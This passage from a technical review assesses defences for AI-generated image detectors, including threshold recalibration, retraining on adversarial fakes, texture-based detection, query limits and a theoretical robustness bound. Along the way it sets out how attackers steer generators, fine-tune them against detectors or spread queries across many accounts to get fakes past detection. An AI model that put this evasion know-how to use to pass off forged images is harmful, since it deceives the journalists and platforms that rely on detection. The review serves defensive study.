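These gains are large, but the test overstates how well they would hold up in practice. In the test, the attacks push fakes towards "real" and photographs towards "fake", so the direction of the push reveals the true label. Reversing it can produce the right answer even when the detector performs poorly on unaltered images. With TRIM, for example, UnivFD trained on ProGAN correctly labelled only 66.4% of unaltered GenImage pictures, but 99.4% of those attacked with PGD. A forger would attack only the fakes, so the relevant measure for ordinary photographs is accuracy on unaltered images. On unaltered GenImage pictures, TRIM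 more than doubled the error rate, from 5.4% to 11.9%.

The adapted attacks were also fairly mild. One was PGD with a smaller budget, and the other stopped as soon as the label changed. Neither accounted for the blurring and cropping, although attackers can optimise for random processing, as Budhkar and colleagues did. The attacks also did not exploit the reversal rule. If an attacker made the detector unnaturally certain that a fake is fake, the first step would relabel it as real.

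TRIM might miss steered images. It looks for unusual confidence or a label that slight processing can change, and a steered image need not have either. Zhang and colleagues did not test a steered generator. Their closest test was StealthDiffusion, which perturbs a finished fake and then refines it. TRIM's accuracy on those images was above 93% in seven of the eight combinations of detector and dataset, and 61.6% in the other.

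### Recalibrating with steered images

Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest using PolyJuice to recalibrate detectors. They add the fakes that fooled a detector to a calibration set and choose a new threshold. For the detector RINE on images from FLUX-dev, this cut the miss rate from 52.0% to 21.8%, the largest improvement they report at that resolution. At 512 pixels, the miss rate for the same pair fell from 69.4% to 41.4%.

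All these miss rates are for ordinary, unsteered images. They show that the new threshold helps catch more ordinary fakes, but not whether it helps catch steered ones.

The paper also doesn't report how many real photographs the recalibrated detectors flagged. The method tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. Suppose four photographs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and two ordinary fakes score 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.55 would separate the two groups without errors. Adding two steered fakes that score 0.35 and 0.38 moves the best threshold to 0.35, where the detector catches all four fakes but also flags one of the four photographs.

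Something similar may have happened to RINE. Recalibration changes only the threshold, so if a detector then misses fewer fakes from the same set, the threshold must have fallen. A lower threshold either raises the false positive rate or leaves it the same. The AUC can't have changed, because every image keeps its score.

Dehdashtian and colleagues also recalibrated the detectors in another experiment, using, according to the main text, only photographs and ordinary fakes from the generator in question. To help judge whether the steered images helped, the table compares the miss rates for unsteered images at 256 pixels.

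| Detector and generator | Before | After, ordinary fakes only | After, with steered fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFD, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 13.4% | 18.3% | 7.5% |
| UFD, FLUX-dev | 69.2% | 33.7% | 47.0% |
| UFD, FLUX-schnell | 64.3% | 40.0% | 43.7% |
| RINE, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 15.1% | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| RINE, FLUX-dev | 52.0% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| RINE, FLUX-schnell | 39.6% | 20.5% | 18.4% |
| **Average** | 42.3% | 23.7% | 23.7% |

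Steered and ordinary fakes gave the same average miss rate. Steered fakes gave a lower rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5, ordinary fakes gave a lower rate for UFD on both versions of FLUX, and the two tied on the paper's best example. Because the false positive rates are missing, even these differences could come from stricter or looser thresholds.

The appendix describes a calibration set of $n$ steered images, $n$ ordinary fakes and $2n$ photographs, where $n$ is below 1,000, but it assigns this set to the experiment that, according to the main text, used only ordinary fakes. The column name in the same sentence belongs to the other experiment, so this is probably a slip and the comparison above is valid. If it isn't a slip, both experiments used steered images and there is no ordinary baseline. Either way, the results don't show that steered images improve recalibration.

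The only results for fresh attacks come from the experiment that apparently used only ordinary fakes. Newly steered images still passed between 29.3% and 90.8% of the time in that experiment. No one has published results for detectors recalibrated with steered images and then tested against a new attack.

Dehdashtian and colleagues mention two further defences without testing them. One is to retrain the detector on steered images instead of only moving its threshold. The other is to train it so that the fakes it misses no longer differ systematically from those it catches. PolyJuice would then have no direction to find, because the average latents of the two groups would be the same.

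### Training on discovered failures

*Where Detectors Fail*, from May 2026, does retrain the detector. Its method, PROBE, starts by fine-tuning a generator to fool the detector, which amounts to a universal unrestricted attack with white-box access. If $p(\text{fake} \mid x)$ is the detector's output for an image $x$, the tuning minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\big(1-p(\text{fake}\mid x)\big)\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{perc}}.$$

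The first term rewards images that pass as real. The second, $L_{\text{perc}}$, penalises perceptual differences from the original generator's output for the same noise and prompt, to keep the images realistic. The developers then fine-tune the detector on photographs, ordinary fakes and these harder fakes.

Average balanced accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 63.5% to 78.1% for a ResNet-50 detector and from 87.4% to 93.9% for one built on DINOv2. Many of the test images came from generators that PROBE had not used, and some from social media. Extra data alone doesn't explain the gain, as a comparison on five of the benchmarks shows:

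| Fakes added to the ResNet-50's training data | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| More ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.5% |
| The same images, perturbed with PGD | 70.6% |
| Images with PGD applied to their latents | 70.2% |
| PROBE images | 76.0% |

Images perturbed with PGD helped here, whereas adversarial training made the detectors of Zhang and colleagues collapse. But the goal here was only to make the detector better at recognising other fakes, and the ResNet-50 didn't have to withstand new attacks.

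Most of the improvement came from the first round of PROBE, and two more rounds added only 1.3 and 0.7 percentage points. Using three generators instead of one, with the same total number of images, raised the ResNet-50's average to 80.2%. Using several detectors to guide the search made little difference.

These results measure generalisation, or accuracy on images that nobody had tuned to fool the improved detector. An attacker could tune a generator against the new version, or collect its labels and compute new steering directions. The small gains from later rounds don't show whether such an attack would work, because they are also gains in benchmark accuracy. PROBE also left a weakness that matters for PolyJuice, since the DINOv2 version reached only 66.8% accuracy on FLUX images, up from 49.3%.

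### Looking for evidence that is harder to remove

Makers can also base detectors on more durable evidence. In *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) use texture. When they averaged 5,000 images from each generator to blur out the content, most of what remained was a texture pattern that differed between generators. Reconstruction-based detectors don't look promising. Demchenko and colleagues found that attacks on one transfer to others because the detectors share the same principle.

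A new generator will have a new pattern, so the detector DTS-Det is designed not to memorise particular patterns. It removes an image's coarse content, analyses how local textures relate to the wider arrangement, and uses the result to direct the attention of a DINOv3 encoder towards informative patches. A second encoder processes the image's content. DTS-Det was 99.6% accurate on its developers' own benchmark of 13 generators.

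The detector DTS-Det was tested in July 2026 against two kinds of evasion. The first was reconstruction, in which an attacker passes a fake through a generator again to overwrite its traces. DTS-Det's accuracy fell to 95.2%, while that of AIDE, an earlier detector, fell from 87.3% to 49.9%. The reconstructed images all came from one generator, Bagel, but the starting figures are averages over 13 generators. On unaltered Bagel images, DTS-Det scored 99.2% and AIDE 82.7%, so both losses are slightly smaller than they appear. The published accuracy of F3Net, a frequency-based detector, fell from 78.9% to 50.2%, but it scored only 55.0% on unaltered Bagel images, so most of that drop was not due to reconstruction.

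The second test used transferred perturbations from the RAID dataset. DTS-Det was 94.1% accurate on unperturbed images, and 88.1%, 78.4% and 81.6% accurate at perturbation budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The slight rise at the largest budget may mean that heavy noise itself looks synthetic to the detector, as Mavali and colleagues suspected for the commercial detector HIVE.

The developers sometimes call these attacks "adaptive", but nobody adapted them to DTS-Det. The developers' threat model gives the attacker no access to the detector's weights or outputs, which excludes both PolyJuice and white-box attacks. Steering acts before the decoder produces pixels, so it could still change an image's texture.

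### Hiding scores and limiting queries

An operator can also reduce what attackers learn from the detector by returning only hard labels or by limiting how many images each user may submit. The two measures affect different attacks.

| Attack | Effect of hiding scores | Effect of limiting queries |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation computed on a surrogate | None | None |
| Score-guided generation (TIGA) | Removes the signal that corrects its search | Strong, at 1,000 queries per picture |
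| Pixel search with hard labels | None | Strong, at thousands of queries per picture |
| Training a generator on the detector's score | Weakens the reward, and removes it when all images in a group get the same label | Slows training |
| Steering (PolyJuice) | None | Slows the collection of 42,000 to 156,000 labels |
| Generating again | None | Slight, at 1.5 to 7.8 attempts per accepted picture |

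Neither measure helps if the detector's weights are public, because attackers can then run it themselves.

PolyJuice's threat model has few requirements, but one is that the attacker can make enough queries, which a strict limit could prevent. If each account could get only 100 labels a day, an attacker would need more than four years to collect 156,000 labels with one account, but 16 days with 100 accounts.

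A platform that removes or tags the images its detector flags reveals a hard label for each upload, even if it hides the scores. Hiding scores also makes the detector less useful to honest users, such as a journalist checking a photograph, who could no longer tell a high-confidence result from a borderline one.

Some attacks need no live access to the detector. In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary ResNet-18 to distinguish watermarked images from others, then ran PGD on that network. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, the attack cut the AUC of the real detector for the Tree-Ring watermark to 0.14. An attacker could collect the watermarked images from the internet, so a query limit would not have stopped this attack.

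### A theoretical limit

As generators improve, their images may resemble photographs so closely that some detectors cannot work well. Saberi and colleagues prove a version of this for detectors that are stable under random noise.

Suppose a detector converts each image $x$ into features $\phi(x)$ and decides from those. The proof assumes that adding random noise of size $\sigma$ to the features leaves the label unchanged with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance between real and fake images, which is the least average distance that one group's features would have to move to match the other's. Then

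$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\psi - \frac{\psi^2}{2}\right) + \frac{1+2\alpha-2\alpha^2}{2(1-\alpha)}, \qquad \psi = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

for normally distributed noise. The error function erf rises from 0 towards 1, so $\psi$ is small when the groups are close together compared with the noise. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the bound gives:

| Distance between real and fake, divided by noise size | Highest possible AUC |
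|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 4 | No limit below 1 |

The reasoning is that if real and fake features are close together, noise can easily move an image's features from one group into the other. A detector that keeps its label despite the noise then can't separate the two groups well.

The bound therefore describes a trade-off between accuracy and stability, and a detector can still be accurate if it is fragile. Suppose every fake were identical to some photograph except for one pixel that was slightly too bright. The distance between the groups would be tiny, yet a detector that checked only that pixel could be perfect until someone changed it. So the theorem implies that better generators make detection harder to combine with robustness, but not that they make detection impossible.

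The distance also depends on the detector's features. Images that look more realistic to people are not necessarily closer to photographs in those features, and a new detector with better features might separate the two again. The theorem is also about random noise in the features, whereas attackers choose their changes and apply them to pixels or latents.

The experiments cover a narrower case than the theorem. Saberi and colleagues trained face-manipulation detectors with increasing amounts of feature noise and found that the AUC fell as stability rose. The fakes came from two older face-swapping methods, not text-to-image generators.

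$W$ is the important quantity for an unrestricted attack because the attacker can change the distribution of fakes itself. Training a generator on a detector's score could reduce the distance in that detector's features, as could steering. Nobody has measured by how much, so we can't yet use the theorem to calculate how well a robust version of UFD or RINE could do against steered images.
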